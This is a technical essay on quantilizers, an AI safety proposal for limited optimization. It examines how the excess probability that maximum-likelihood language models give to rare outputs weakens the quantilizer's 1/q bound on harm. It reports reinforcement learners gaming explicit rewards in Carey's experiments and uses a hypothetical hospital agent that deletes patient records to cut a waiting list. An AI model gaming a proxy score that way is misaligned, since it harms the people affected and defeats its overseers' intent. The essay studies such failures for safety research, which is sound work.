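# Rare outputs of maximum-likelihood imitators, truncation sampling, and the quantilizer's safety bound

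## What does a quantilizer promise, and what does it need from a model of human behavior?

A large language model starts out as an imitator, a program trained to reproduce human writing. The training method, maximum likelihood, adjusts the model to give as much probability as it can to a huge sample of human text. The result is a probability distribution over possible texts. Most of the probability goes to texts a person might well have written, but some goes to texts that people seldom or never produce, and there are so many of these that their tiny probabilities can add up.

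In everyday use, a rare output is often just a strange word in an otherwise decent paragraph, and engineers commonly deal with it by removing the least likely words before each draw. Rare outputs matter more for the quantilizer, a proposal in AI safety for an agent that picks at random among the better-scoring actions in a human-like distribution instead of searching for the single best action. A short proof shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most a fixed multiple of that distribution's expected harm. But the proof takes the distribution as given, and for open-ended tasks the obvious candidate is a trained imitator, which produces rare outputs of its own.

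### Imitators, tokens and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary that usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. At each step the model scores every token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Plain sampling uses these probabilities to draw the next token from the full vocabulary, appends it to the text and repeats.

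Temperature is the number the model divides its scores by before converting them to probabilities. At temperature 1, the model samples from the distribution it learned. If one token is 100 times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is 10,000 times as likely at temperature 0.5 and 10 times as likely at temperature 2. Raising the temperature therefore moves probability into the tail, the many outputs that each have low probability, and lowering it does the reverse.

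"Output" can mean a single token or a whole action, such as a complete email, program or business plan. Safety arguments about quantilizers concern whole actions. The distinction matters because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so even an ordinary page has a minuscule probability. A disastrous program can also consist entirely of common tokens. In what follows, P is the true human distribution over actions, M is the distribution the imitator has learned, and C is the set of catastrophic actions. P(C) is then the chance that a human action is catastrophic, and M(C) is the chance that a plain sample from the imitator is.

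Most of the models that people actually use are no longer pure imitators. Developers take the pretrained model and train it further on instructions, human preferences or rewards, and this post-training deliberately moves the distribution away from what people would write. The pure imitator is the pretrained model before those steps. (Engineers often call it a "base model", which is unfortunate, because the "base distribution" of a quantilizer is a separate idea that happens to use the same word.)

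### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI and ethics. She was addressing the problem of agents that maximize expected utility when the utility function omits something their operators care about. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Kosoy (2018), in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, calls the general failure "Extremal Goodhart", in which aggressively optimizing a proxy for the true goal tends to lead outside the region where the proxy is useful.

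A quantilizer is defined by a base distribution B over actions, a utility score U, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by U, keeps the highest-ranked ones until their total probability under B reaches q, and samples from those in proportion to B. An action that straddles the cutoff counts with only as much of its probability as is needed to reach q.

Suppose an assistant has the task of shortening a hospital's waiting list, and its score is the number of names that come off the list. With q = 0.1 and some invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

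| Action | Score | Probability under B | Probability under the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete patients' records | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Reorganize the operating schedule | 300 | 0.0499 | 0.499 |
| Open evening clinics | 200 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Send reminder letters | 50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

A maximizer deletes the records every time. The quantilizer does it once in a thousand decisions, which is ten times the rate under B, and ten times is the most that q = 0.1 allows for any action. In general, if Q is the quantilizer's distribution, then Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q for every action a. The bound on harm follows immediately. Let c(a) be any cost function that is never negative. Then

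$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{B(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a B(a)\,c(a).$$

A q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. As MIRI explains Taylor's result, the expected cost is at most 10 times the base distribution's for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

If the cost is 1 for catastrophic actions, the set C, and 0 for all others, the inequality becomes Q(C) ≤ B(C)/q. As an illustration, if one in 1,000,000 human actions is catastrophic and B is the human distribution, then at most one in 10,000 actions by a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is catastrophic. The quantilizer reaches that limit only if every catastrophic action scores in the top 1%. If catastrophes were independent of the score, the rate would stay at one in 1,000,000. The theorem is attractive because nobody has to know which of these cases holds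 or write down the cost function.

The guarantee is still fairly modest, since a bound of one in 10,000 per decision allows an expected total of one catastrophe over 10,000 decisions. If q is as small as B(C), the bound reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out.

The bound covers a single draw of a whole action. If a designer instead quantilized each token separately with q = 0.5, each token's probability could double, so a particular sequence of 20 tokens could become 2^20, or about a million, times as likely. The bound would then no longer limit the probability of a one-in-a-million sequence. If the harm of a sequence were the sum of separate harms from each choice, repeated quantilizing would keep the factor 1/q, but the harm of a program comes from the combination of its tokens. This is one way to understand Taylor's finding, reported by MIRI, that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated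 games.

### Why no other strategy does better at the same risk

The density ratio of an action is how many times more likely the action is under one distribution than under another. For a quantilizer relative to its base distribution, this ratio never exceeds 1/q. Ryan Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) restates the two steps of Taylor's optimality result with proofs and studies when quantilization outperforms the alternatives.

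For any strategy, let t be its largest density ratio relative to the base distribution B. An adversary who chooses the hidden cost can put all of it on the action where the ratio is t, and the strategy's expected cost is then t times that of B. So no strategy can guarantee a cost factor smaller than its largest ratio. If a strategy ever picks an action to which B gives zero probability, it can guarantee no finite factor, because the adversary can make that action's cost arbitrarily large without changing the expected cost under B.

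With the ceiling fixed at 1/q, no strategy has higher expected utility than the quantilizer. The quantilizer gives the best action as much probability as the ceiling permits, then the second best, and so on until the probability runs out. Any other strategy under the same ceiling could raise its expected utility by moving probability from a worse action to a better one, unless the actions involved have equal scores. In that case, the two strategies can tie.

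Carey places the result in a wider setting, the "robust reward problem". The true performance of an action is its explicit reward U plus an implicit reward I that the agent does not observe. Human demonstrations supply a distribution over actions, and all the agent knows about I is that it averages at least −k over that distribution. A teacher may therefore leave things out of the instructions, but must then demonstrate them reasonably well. If I is never above zero, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q. With k = 0.5, that penalty is 5 at q = 0.1 and 50 at q = 0.01, so the stricter selection improves the guarantee only if it raises the expected explicit reward by more than 45.

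When q = 1, the quantilizer is a pure imitator. It samples from the whole base distribution, so the density ratio is 1 everywhere and the hidden loss is at most k. Lowering q trades safety for utility, and as q approaches zero, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer that picks only from actions the demonstrations contain.

The result depends on hidden rewards having an upper limit. Carey shows that if an action can have hidden benefits of up to c, the guarantee gets worse by a further c(1 − q)/q. Demonstrations might look acceptable on average only because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and the quantilizer may keep the harms and drop the benefits. If neither benefits nor harms are limited, only exact imitation has any guarantee, because a strategy that takes one action slightly more often than the demonstrator, and another slightly less often, can lose without limit. Strictly,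 this means no trained imitator has a guarantee either, since M never equals P exactly. This is an extreme worst case, and it would be odd to conclude that a nearly perfect copy of human behavior is dangerous, but it shows how heavily the simple bound depends on the assumption that cost is non-negative.

Carey's analysis also covers algorithms that add an imitation term to the reward and then choose the action with the highest total. With a continuum of actions, any single action has probability zero under the demonstrations, so these algorithms lose the guarantee altogether. The guarantee depends on the largest density ratio between the algorithm's actions and the demonstrations, and adding an imitation term to the score doesn't bound that ratio.

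### Where the base distribution would come from

Designers still need a way to get B. In the forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) says that they need a base distribution they trust, one they could sample many times without ever hitting a bad output, and that nobody knows how to write such a distribution down explicitly. The natural alternative, which he traces to section 3.1 of Taylor's paper, is to train a generative model on human actions. A pretrained language model is the obvious candidate. One would describe a task, have the model continue the text as a competent and decent person would, and treat the distribution over continuations as B. In the notation above, this sets B = M, in the hope that M is close to P.

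The demand for many clean samples and the 1/q bound are the same requirement. A simple way to approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is to draw 100 candidate actions from the imitator and take the one with the highest score. The agent can only act catastrophically if at least one of the 100 candidates is catastrophic, and the chance of that is at most 100 × M(C). If the imitator gives C any probability, a catastrophic candidate is always possible, so a designer can only hope that M(C) is small enough to make one unlikely over all the draws the system will ever make.

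P also has to cover a variety of human actions. A perfect prediction of one person in one situation might put nearly all its probability on a single action, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to select from. P therefore has to describe what many capable people might do, or what one person might do on many different days.

Some small experiments have tested learned quantilizers. Carey ranked human demonstrations by explicit reward, trained neural networks to imitate those in the top fraction, and compared them with plain imitators and with reinforcement learners that maximized the explicit reward. The tasks were variants of the control problems Mountain Car (901 human trajectories) and Hopper (3,835) and of the Atari game Video Pinball (380). The reinforcement learners gamed the explicit reward in all three, and the quantilizers beat them on true performance. Compared with the plain imitators,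 the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

This is the opposite of what we would expect from the theory, since Video Pinball was the only one of the three where the guarantee applied. Carey lists two possible sources of error. The networks saw only samples from the base distribution, and they only approximated the quantilizer they were supposed to implement. Doing worse than imitation doesn't contradict the bound, which allows up to 1/q times the cost. Five training runs per setting with small datasets are weak evidence about a large language model, but at any scale, the distribution a network learns differs from the one in the theorem. LessWrong's reference entry, *Quantilization*, accordingly treats the quantilizer more as a theoretical tool than a practical design.

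### Two different things in the tail

A learned distribution has bad actions in its tail for two reasons. The first is that people occasionally do terrible things. An imitator asked for a plan to raise money quickly should give some probability to fraud, because some people commit fraud. The problem is probably larger for a model of text than for a model of behavior, since people write about many crimes, in novels and elsewhere, that they would never commit. All of this is part of P, and a perfect imitator would reproduce it.

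The second reason is excess mass, the probability that M gives to outputs beyond what P gives them. Here the imitator might produce a payment order that splices two account numbers together, or a plan whose fourth step undoes its second, things that hardly any person would write. This part comes from the model. Adding the two together gives

$$Q(C) \;\le\; \frac{M(C)}{q} \;\le\; \frac{P(C) + \text{excess mass on } C}{q}.$$

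In the worked example, the numerator was just the human rate of one in a million. A learned base distribution may put more probability on C than humans do, and that excess must also be about one in a million or less for the bound to stay near one in 10,000, which the theorem does not guarantee.

More data and better training can shrink the excess mass, but they leave the human part unchanged. To reduce the human part, a designer has to change whom the model imitates, by choosing the training data or the prompt more carefully. Some of the tail is worth keeping, because unusually good ideas are rare actions too, and a quantilizer with a small q gets its utility mainly by finding actions that people take only occasionally.

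## Why does maximum-likelihood training give probability to things people almost never do?

With unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution, maximum-likelihood training would bring M to P and the excess mass to zero. Real training stops short of P, and the remaining errors are lopsided because the loss rises much more when the model leaves out something people do than when it adds something they don't.

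### What the training loss measures

Suppose the training set is a long list of human actions drawn from P. Maximum likelihood picks the M with the highest average log probability over that list. As the list grows, this average approaches the sum of P(a) ln M(a) over all actions. The KL divergence from P to M, which is the expected log ratio of the two distributions under P, contains the same sum:

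$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} = \sum_a P(a)\ln P(a) \;-\; \sum_a P(a)\ln M(a).$$

The first sum on the right depends only on what people do, so maximizing likelihood is the same as minimizing KL(P‖M). The divergence is zero when M equals P and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

The formula weights each log ratio by P(a), so an output that people never produce has weight zero. Giving it probability raises the loss only by taking probability away from human actions. If a perfect model is mixed with 1% junk J, so that M = 0.99P + 0.01J, then M(a) is at least 0.99P(a) for every action, and the divergence is at most −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 nats per action, whatever the junk is.

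Now suppose we cut the probability of one human action in a perfect model from 0.01 to 0.000001 and scale up the others to fill the gap. The log ratio for that action is ln(10,000), about 9.2, which adds 0.092 nats to the loss when weighted by the action's true probability of 0.01. Scaling up the other actions reduces the loss by 0.010, so the net increase is about 0.08 nats. Both errors misplace about 1% of the probability, but the omission adds eight times as much loss as the junk. An objective with this asymmetry is called mass-covering. If the model gives a human action a probability of exactly zero, the loss is infinite. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) attributes much low-quality machine text to this property.

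Even 1% junk could make a quantilizer's safety bound useless. If all of it fell in C, M(C) would rise from one in a million to about 1%. At q = 0.01, the bound M(C)/q would then reach 1, which rules nothing out. The training loss would rise by only 0.01 nats.

In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) consider a model that outputs noise 99% of the time and samples from an excellent image model the other 1%. It gives any real image at least a hundredth of the probability the excellent model does, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most ln(100), about 4.6 nats. (They credit the argument to van den Oord and Dambre.) By comparison, competing models can differ by thousands of nats even on 32-by-32-pixel images. The same bound holds for text, where 4.6 nats over a 1,000-token document is less than 0.005 nats per token.

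Theis and colleagues add that such a mixture might still work well in practice. If it were given most of a real image and asked to fill in the rest, it would behave almost exactly like the excellent model, because the noise component would hardly ever have produced the part already there. A sensible prompt has the same effect on a language model. But the model can also start producing junk after the prompt, and the same inequality then applies to the continuations.

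This loss penalizes a model only slightly for giving probability to junk, but it does penalize it, so the model must have a reason to do so. The simplest reason is that the model can't fit the shape of the data. Suppose 80% of the data points cluster around 0 and 20% around 10, each cluster with a standard deviation of 1, and we fit a single bell curve by maximum likelihood. The best curve has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4.1. It can't cover both clusters without also covering the gap, so about 29% of its probability lies between 3 and 7, where only about 0.1% of the data are. These numbers are invented, but Theis and colleagues and Kang and Hashimoto both use versions of the example. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) also uses one, and calls the effect "data void overestimation".

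### Where the excess comes from in a language model

A language model is far more flexible than a bell curve, but it has constraints too, including softmax, the function that converts its scores into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Since e to any power is positive, no token gets a probability of exactly zero, and neither does any string of tokens. The probability can still be tiny, because a token whose score is 30 below the top score has a probability under one in ten trillion. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) similarly notes that a model that gives every string some probability will produce some falsehoods, but that the rate could be negligible. Small probabilities can also add up. If 50,000 unlikely tokens have an average probability of one in ten million, their total is 0.5% per step, so the chance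 of producing an unlikely token depends on how low training pushes the scores.

The output layer also ties the scores together. The model condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers and computes each token's score as a weighted sum of them, with fixed weights for each token. Usually d is much smaller than the vocabulary, so the model can't set every score independently, and raising one token's score tends to raise the scores of tokens with similar weights. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) show in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that if the model's log probabilities are arranged in a table with one row per token and one column per context, the table has rank at most d + 1. If the true table has a higher rank, some of the model's entries must be wrong, however long it trains.

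Yang and colleagues hypothesized in earlier work that the true table has such a high rank, and Finlayson and colleagues expect overestimates to have several sources. Finlayson and colleagues also prove that a limit on underestimation implies a limit on overestimation. If M(x) is at least e^−δ P(x) for every token x, then M(x) never exceeds P(x) by more than 1 − e^−δ, because the probabilities add up to 1. A model that never underestimates a token by more than about 1% of its true probability (δ = 0.01) could therefore still give a single token almost a full percentage point too much.

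The problem of events missing from the training data would remain even with a perfectly flexible output layer. The standard Good-Turing estimate of their total probability is the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If we remove one item at random from the sample, the chance that it doesn't appear among the rest is exactly this share. That is a good approximation of the chance that the next item will be new.

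Suppose a model learns from 1,000 records of what engineers did during an outage, and 200 of those records describe an action that appears only once. We can then estimate that about 20% of future actions will be new. Suppose also that 10,000 plausible actions are missing from the records. Engineers would only ever take 500 of them, but the model can't tell which 500 from the data. If it spreads its 20% evenly, it puts 19% on actions no engineer would take. If it put nothing on new actions, its loss would be infinite the first time one occurred. Better knowledge of outages would help the model identify the 500, so the probability it wrongly gives to the others should shrink as models improve, but it can only disappear if the data are enough to determine which untried actions people would take.

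Developers often train a language model on each text just once, so almost every training step scores the model on text it hasn't been trained on. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, suggest that this is why models give some probability to unexpected words in every context. They offer this as an intuition and don't test it.

A related problem arises when the writer knew something the model does not. Kang and Hashimoto sorted 300 news headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts absent from the accompanying text, such as the day of the week. A model that has only the text must spread its probability over several days, most of them wrong. The average loss on these headlines was 34.3, against 20.5 for headlines that followed from the text, so a model that lowers its loss on this dataset will do so partly by getting better at inventing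 plausible details.

### The imitator as truth plus smoothing

Hewitt and colleagues describe the combined result of these pressures with a simple model of a language model. For the next token x in a given context,

$$M(x) = \lambda P(x) + (1-\lambda)N(x),$$

where N is a smoothing distribution and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the truth. They assume that N is close to uniform over the vocabulary and that λ never falls below some constant near 1, for which they suggest 0.8 as an example. With λ = 0.8 and a vocabulary of 50,000, a token that people never use in that context gets a probability of about four in a million. If most of the vocabulary consists of such tokens, their total comes to nearly 20%.

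Hewitt and colleagues' third assumption is that smoothing is weaker where the true distribution has higher entropy, meaning that it is more spread out. They make the smoothing weight, 1 − λ, proportional to e^−h, where h is the entropy. For equally likely continuations, entropy is the logarithm of their number, so a context with ten times as many has a tenth of the smoothing. Together, the assumptions set an upper bound on the probability of any token that people never use, and they derive their truncation rules from that bound.

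They say the entropy assumption is probably the weakest. They defend it by arguing that the highest-entropy contexts tend to be ones like a sentence beginning with "The", where the model has learned from very many examples. They also argue that if the model is close to the truth overall, heavy smoothing of a high-entropy distribution would move it too far from the truth. But an obscure context with many possible continuations and very few examples can also have high entropy, and we would expect the model's estimates to be poor there.

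The near-uniform assumption matters more for quantilizers, and it doesn't fit the outage example, where the excess went to plausible actions. It does hold for some older systems. A 5-gram model predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words, and engineers add the smoothing by hand. When Hewitt and colleagues sampled from one with uniform smoothing, the text turned into nonsense once the model had drawn a word from outside the counts. A neural network generalizes from similar contexts, so its errors should tend to resemble what people do. Uniform errors mostly produce gibberish, and a gibberish payment order probably fails, whereas an order that looks right but has one wrong digit in the account number might go through.

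### Why calibrated models make false statements

Kalai and Vempala used the Good-Turing estimate to prove a lower limit on how often a calibrated language model makes plausible errors. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala group statements by how much probability the model M gives them, and they call M calibrated if each group has the same total probability under M as under P, the distribution the training data came from.

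The setting is idealized in the model's favor. Each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, such as who ate what for lunch and where, and every training document is true. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, and nothing in the data makes one unseen statement more likely than another. Since P gives falsehoods no probability, the model's rate of falsehoods equals its excess mass on them.

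A model that only repeated its training documents would never be wrong, but it would be miscalibrated. The facts in those documents would have a total probability of 1 under M, whereas under P some probability belongs to true facts that the documents happen to omit. A calibrated model has to put at least roughly that much probability on unseen statements, almost all of which are false. For n training documents, with a probability of at least 99%,

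$$\text{falsehood rate} \;\ge\; \text{share of one-off facts} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If half of all posts about lunch report a fact that appears only once, a calibrated model makes up about half of its lunches.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to prompts and to answers of "I don't know", and connects it to telling valid statements from errors. The paper turns the model into a classifier that accepts a statement if its probability exceeds a threshold, then tests the classifier on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. Apart from small correction terms, the model generates errors at a rate at least twice the classifier's error rate. The bound also covers errors from weak models. For example, a model that predicts each word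 from only the previous two gives the same probabilities after "was completely out of" whether the right ending is "her mind" or "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time when the two endings are equally common.

The same paper explains why pretraining should produce calibration. Suppose the statements above the threshold have a total probability of 0.7 under M and 0.6 under P. Scaling all of them down by a common factor would lower the training loss, so if a model is flexible enough to make that adjustment but hasn't, its training is not finished. The available evidence fits this explanation. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

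The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is narrower than the title can suggest. It applies to pretrained models that are close to calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed table and otherwise replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood. There is also no statistical pressure of this kind toward errors about facts that appear many times in the data, or about matters that follow rules, such as arithmetic.

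The size of the limit also depends on the assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound becomes vacuous for large training sets unless we assume that unseen statements have equal expected probability. Miao and Kearns (2025) tried to fit coefficients to the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, but the values varied a lot between kinds of model and kinds of data, so they treat the relationship as qualitative. They also note that miscalibration depends on the true distribution, which people often can't observe.

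For a quantilizer, the theorem's main limitation is that it concerns the total of all false statements, so a wrong birthday counts as much as a fraudulent invoice. The proof allows for a model that makes up half of its statements about what people ate for lunch and still has M(C) = 0, but it doesn't show that such a model is likely.

### Objectives that punish excess mass

Other training objectives penalize a model more for giving outputs too much probability. Reverse KL, written KL(M‖P), swaps the two distributions. It averages the log ratio of M to P under M, so it weights each output by how often the model produces it. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between P and M. The table compares the penalties for the two errors from the earlier example, also assuming that people produce the junk with a total probability of one in 100 million. The KL figures are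 in nats.

| Error | KL(P‖M), maximum likelihood | KL(M‖P), reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1% junk | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Cut a human action from 0.01 to 0.000001 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Reverse KL has the opposite asymmetry. If a model reproduces only a fraction s of human behavior and gives zero probability to the rest, its reverse KL is −ln(s). The penalty for dropping 99% of what people do is therefore 4.6 nats, the same as the maximum penalty under maximum likelihood for a model whose output is 99% noise. A quantilizer with such a base distribution could lose most of the unusual good actions it is meant to find.

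Neither reverse KL nor total variation is very sensitive to errors in such small probabilities. Suppose a model gives a probability of one in a million to a kind of catastrophe that people cause one time in a billion. This adds about 0.000006 nats to the reverse KL and 0.000001 to the total variation. All these objectives are averages, so a rare error contributes very little even when the objective penalizes it heavily.

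Reverse KL and total variation are also hard to use on human data, because both require P(a), and nobody can look up the probability that a person would write a given text. Maximum likelihood needs only samples. It also gives some control over total variation, because Pinsker's inequality limits the square of the total variation to at most half of KL(P‖M). This bound is weak, since a divergence of 0.01 nats still allows a total variation of about 0.07.

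Ji and colleagues replace the missing P with a blend of the observed token and the model's own prediction. In effect, their method multiplies the usual log loss by M/(γ + (1 − γ)M), where M is the model's probability for the observed token and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.5 keeps about 91% of its weight, and a token with a probability of 0.001 keeps about 1%. They report less overestimation of degenerate text without a loss of diversity. But for a given γ, the weight depends only on M, so a rare good idea loses as much weight as an equally improbable typing error.

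Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation is a cruder method. It first trains on all the examples, then continues training while skipping those with the highest loss. When they skipped 60% of the examples for headlines, quality rose from 0.58 to 0.70 on their scales and diversity fell from 0.98 to 0.88, which is a good trade for headlines. A generative adversarial network, which trains against a classifier that is trained to distinguish its output from human text, scored 0.75 for quality but only 0.25 for diversity. These models were small by current standards. Kang and Hashimoto also prove an upper bound on total variation, but it includes the term 2c + c², where c is the fraction skipped. At the 60% used for headlines, that term is 1.56. Total variation can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at that setting.

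Reverse KL becomes practical when the target is another model whose probabilities can be computed directly, as in distillation, where a student model learns from a stronger teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student generates responses, and training minimizes the reverse KL from student to teacher on those responses (*Trust Region Policy Distillation*, 2026). *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites as examples the post-training of the Nemotron-Cascade 2 models and the documentation of two training toolkits, verl and Tinker.

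Distillation penalizes the student for giving an output more probability than the teacher does, so it also trains the student to copy any excess probability the teacher gives relative to people. Sampling limits this penalty further, because an output to which the student gives a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million responses. Developers may also leave out low-probability tokens to save computation. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), training computes the divergence over only the top 16 tokens at each position.

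## How inaccurate are learned tails, and how do the errors add up over a long output?

We can't measure a model's excess mass from real text, because the text consists of samples from P without their probabilities. To tell whether an imitator makes a sentence too likely, we'd need to know how likely people are to write it. Counting doesn't help, since most reasonably long sentences occur only once. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, applied the Good-Turing estimate to a sample of web text. After more than 10 million fragments of three or more tokens, there was still a significant chance that the next one would be new.

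The usual test of a language model is its average loss on text it hasn't seen. That loss is the entropy of P plus KL(P‖M), and nobody knows the entropy. According to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026), it is an open question whether the entropy per character of natural language even stays above zero as texts get longer. A model with a loss of 2 nats per token could therefore be 0.5 nats above the minimum, or only 0.001.

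People can also detect gibberish by reading a model's samples, but they can't tell by reading whether the model produces a sensible sentence, or a plausible fraudulent invoice, ten times too often.

### An artificial language with exact probabilities

LeBrun and colleagues got around the problem by using a model as P. They trained a GPT-2-medium from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated its output, sampled at temperature 0.85, as the language to be learned. The true probability of any sequence in this language can be calculated directly. They then trained an LSTM (an older type of network) and GPT-2 models of several sizes on 1 million samples from the language. To test these new models, they drew 500,000 fresh sequences and calculated each one's probability under both the language and the new models. The error for a sequence x is ln M(x) − ln P(x), so an error of −3 means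 the model gives x about a twentieth of its true probability.

The models underestimated the probability of most test sequences, and the rarer the sequence, the larger the shortfall. Underestimation on average was inevitable, because the average of ln M(x) − ln P(x) over samples from P is −KL(P‖M), which is negative for any imperfect model. The dependence on rarity is more informative, and so is the lack of overestimation among the most common sequences, which means the missing probability must have gone to other sequences.

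To find it, LeBrun and colleagues applied up to 30 random edits to each test sequence. Each edit swapped two tokens, or deleted, inserted or replaced one. They scored the resulting 15 million sequences with a GPT-2-medium model trained on 30 million samples. After a few edits the underestimation disappeared, and after more edits the model gave the sequences too much probability. It also overestimated the probability of strings of randomly chosen tokens. So in its tail, the model gave too little probability to unusual but well-formed text in the language and too much to garbled text.

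This is roughly what Hewitt and colleagues' smoothing account predicts. But random edits nearly always produce gibberish, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much excess probability goes to errors that look plausible.

The experiment also shows where the excess is without showing how much there is. A garbled sequence can be a million times too likely under the model and still never appear. The total could come from the same scores, though. Both distributions add up to 1, so the excess on some sequences equals the shortfall on others:

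$$\text{total excess mass} = \sum_x \max\bigl(0,\,P(x)-M(x)\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{M(x)}{P(x)}\right)\right].$$

LeBrun and colleagues plotted log errors instead of this average. If every test sequence had a log error of −3, the total excess would be 95%. In a 20-token sentence, a log error of −3 amounts to an error of only 0.15 nats per token.

Their perplexities suggest that errors of this size are realistic for such models. Perplexity is e raised to the loss per token, so a perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. These are the figures for three GPT-2-medium models on new text from the artificial language:

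| Training | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| From scratch, 1 million samples | 25.4 |
| From scratch, 30 million samples | 21.6 |
| Pretrained on ordinary text, then 1 million samples | 20.9 |

The best of these models can't have a lower loss than a perfect model, so the first model's loss must be at least ln(25.4/20.9), or about 0.2 nats per token, above the minimum. This is approximate because the published figures are averages over sentences. Over 20 tokens, the excess loss comes to about 4 nats, which is hundreds of times the loss added by mixing 1% junk into a perfect model of whole actions.

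More data reduced the error at first, and then the improvement levelled off. The error can fall below that level, since the pretrained model did better with a thirtieth as many samples from the language. But the pretrained models still underestimated the probabilities of most sequences, and those of rare sequences the most. When GPT-2-medium made repeated passes over the same million samples, it learned their probabilities almost exactly by about the fifth pass, whether they were rare or common, but its errors on new sequences remained. It had trouble generalizing, as we'd expect if the excess comes mostly from having to guess which unseen sequences are possible.

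LeBrun and colleagues also varied the temperature of the language itself and found smaller errors for languages with higher entropy. This gives some support to the assumption Hewitt and colleagues were least sure of, that smoothing is weaker where the true distribution is more spread out. The support is weak because LeBrun and colleagues compared whole languages, while the assumption is about different contexts in the same language.

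The main caveat, which LeBrun and colleagues raise, is that nobody knows how much the structure of a model-generated language differs from that of a natural one. They think the artificial language is probably less structured, and they expect this to make it easier to learn. It should also be easier to learn because it was generated by a model from the same family as most of the learners. If so, the errors on real language would be worse.

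These results are good evidence for the direction of the error in models the size of GPT-2, on sequences of at most 128 tokens, but I wouldn't apply the numbers to a modern model trained on vastly more data.

Evidence about newer models is less direct. Tanaka-Ishii compared 100 long texts from each of four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, with novels of similar length by counting repeated strings of every length. In "banana", for example, the letter pairs "an" and "na" each repeat once. These counts grew in a stable pattern in the novels, but in the generated texts the pattern shifted systematically with model size. So the long-range statistics of recent models' text still differ measurably from those of human writing. This is very weak evidence about rare outputs, however, because the models are post-trained and a string that occurs only once doesn't add to the count.

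### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Even for a fixed network, M depends slightly on the software that computes it. In reinforcement learning, developers usually generate text with a fast inference engine and compute the updates with a separate training engine. Both engines use the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders and round at different points, so they compute different probabilities for the same token.

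*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the engines' scores for each token differ by at most a small amount ε. The log probability of a token with probability p then differs by at most about 2ε(1 − p), so rare tokens are the most sensitive. If ε is 0.01, a probability of 99% can change by about 0.02% of its value, and a probability of one in a million by about 2% of its value. The paper describes "unbounded divergence" in the tail, which is a stronger claim than its bound supports.

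They also find that sampled rare tokens tend to have a higher probability in the inference engine than in the training engine, because noise that raises a token's probability in the inference engine also makes that engine more likely to draw it. With random noise of standard deviation 0.01, the typical gap is 0.0001 to 0.0002 nats per rare token, but these gaps are all in the same direction and add up over a long response.

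Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems, with responses of up to 16,384 tokens. Uncorrected training soon collapsed as the two engines' probabilities moved apart. Training stayed stable when they excluded tokens whose probability was less than about 2.3 millionths of the top token's. This suggests that the far tail contributed to the collapse, although the experiment doesn't measure the error in any particular token's probability.

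Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, directly measured the disagreement between engines in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The typical shift hardly depended on how confident the model was. The same shift in log odds changes an unlikely token's probability by a much larger factor than a near-certain token's, so the relative disagreement is again largest in the tail.

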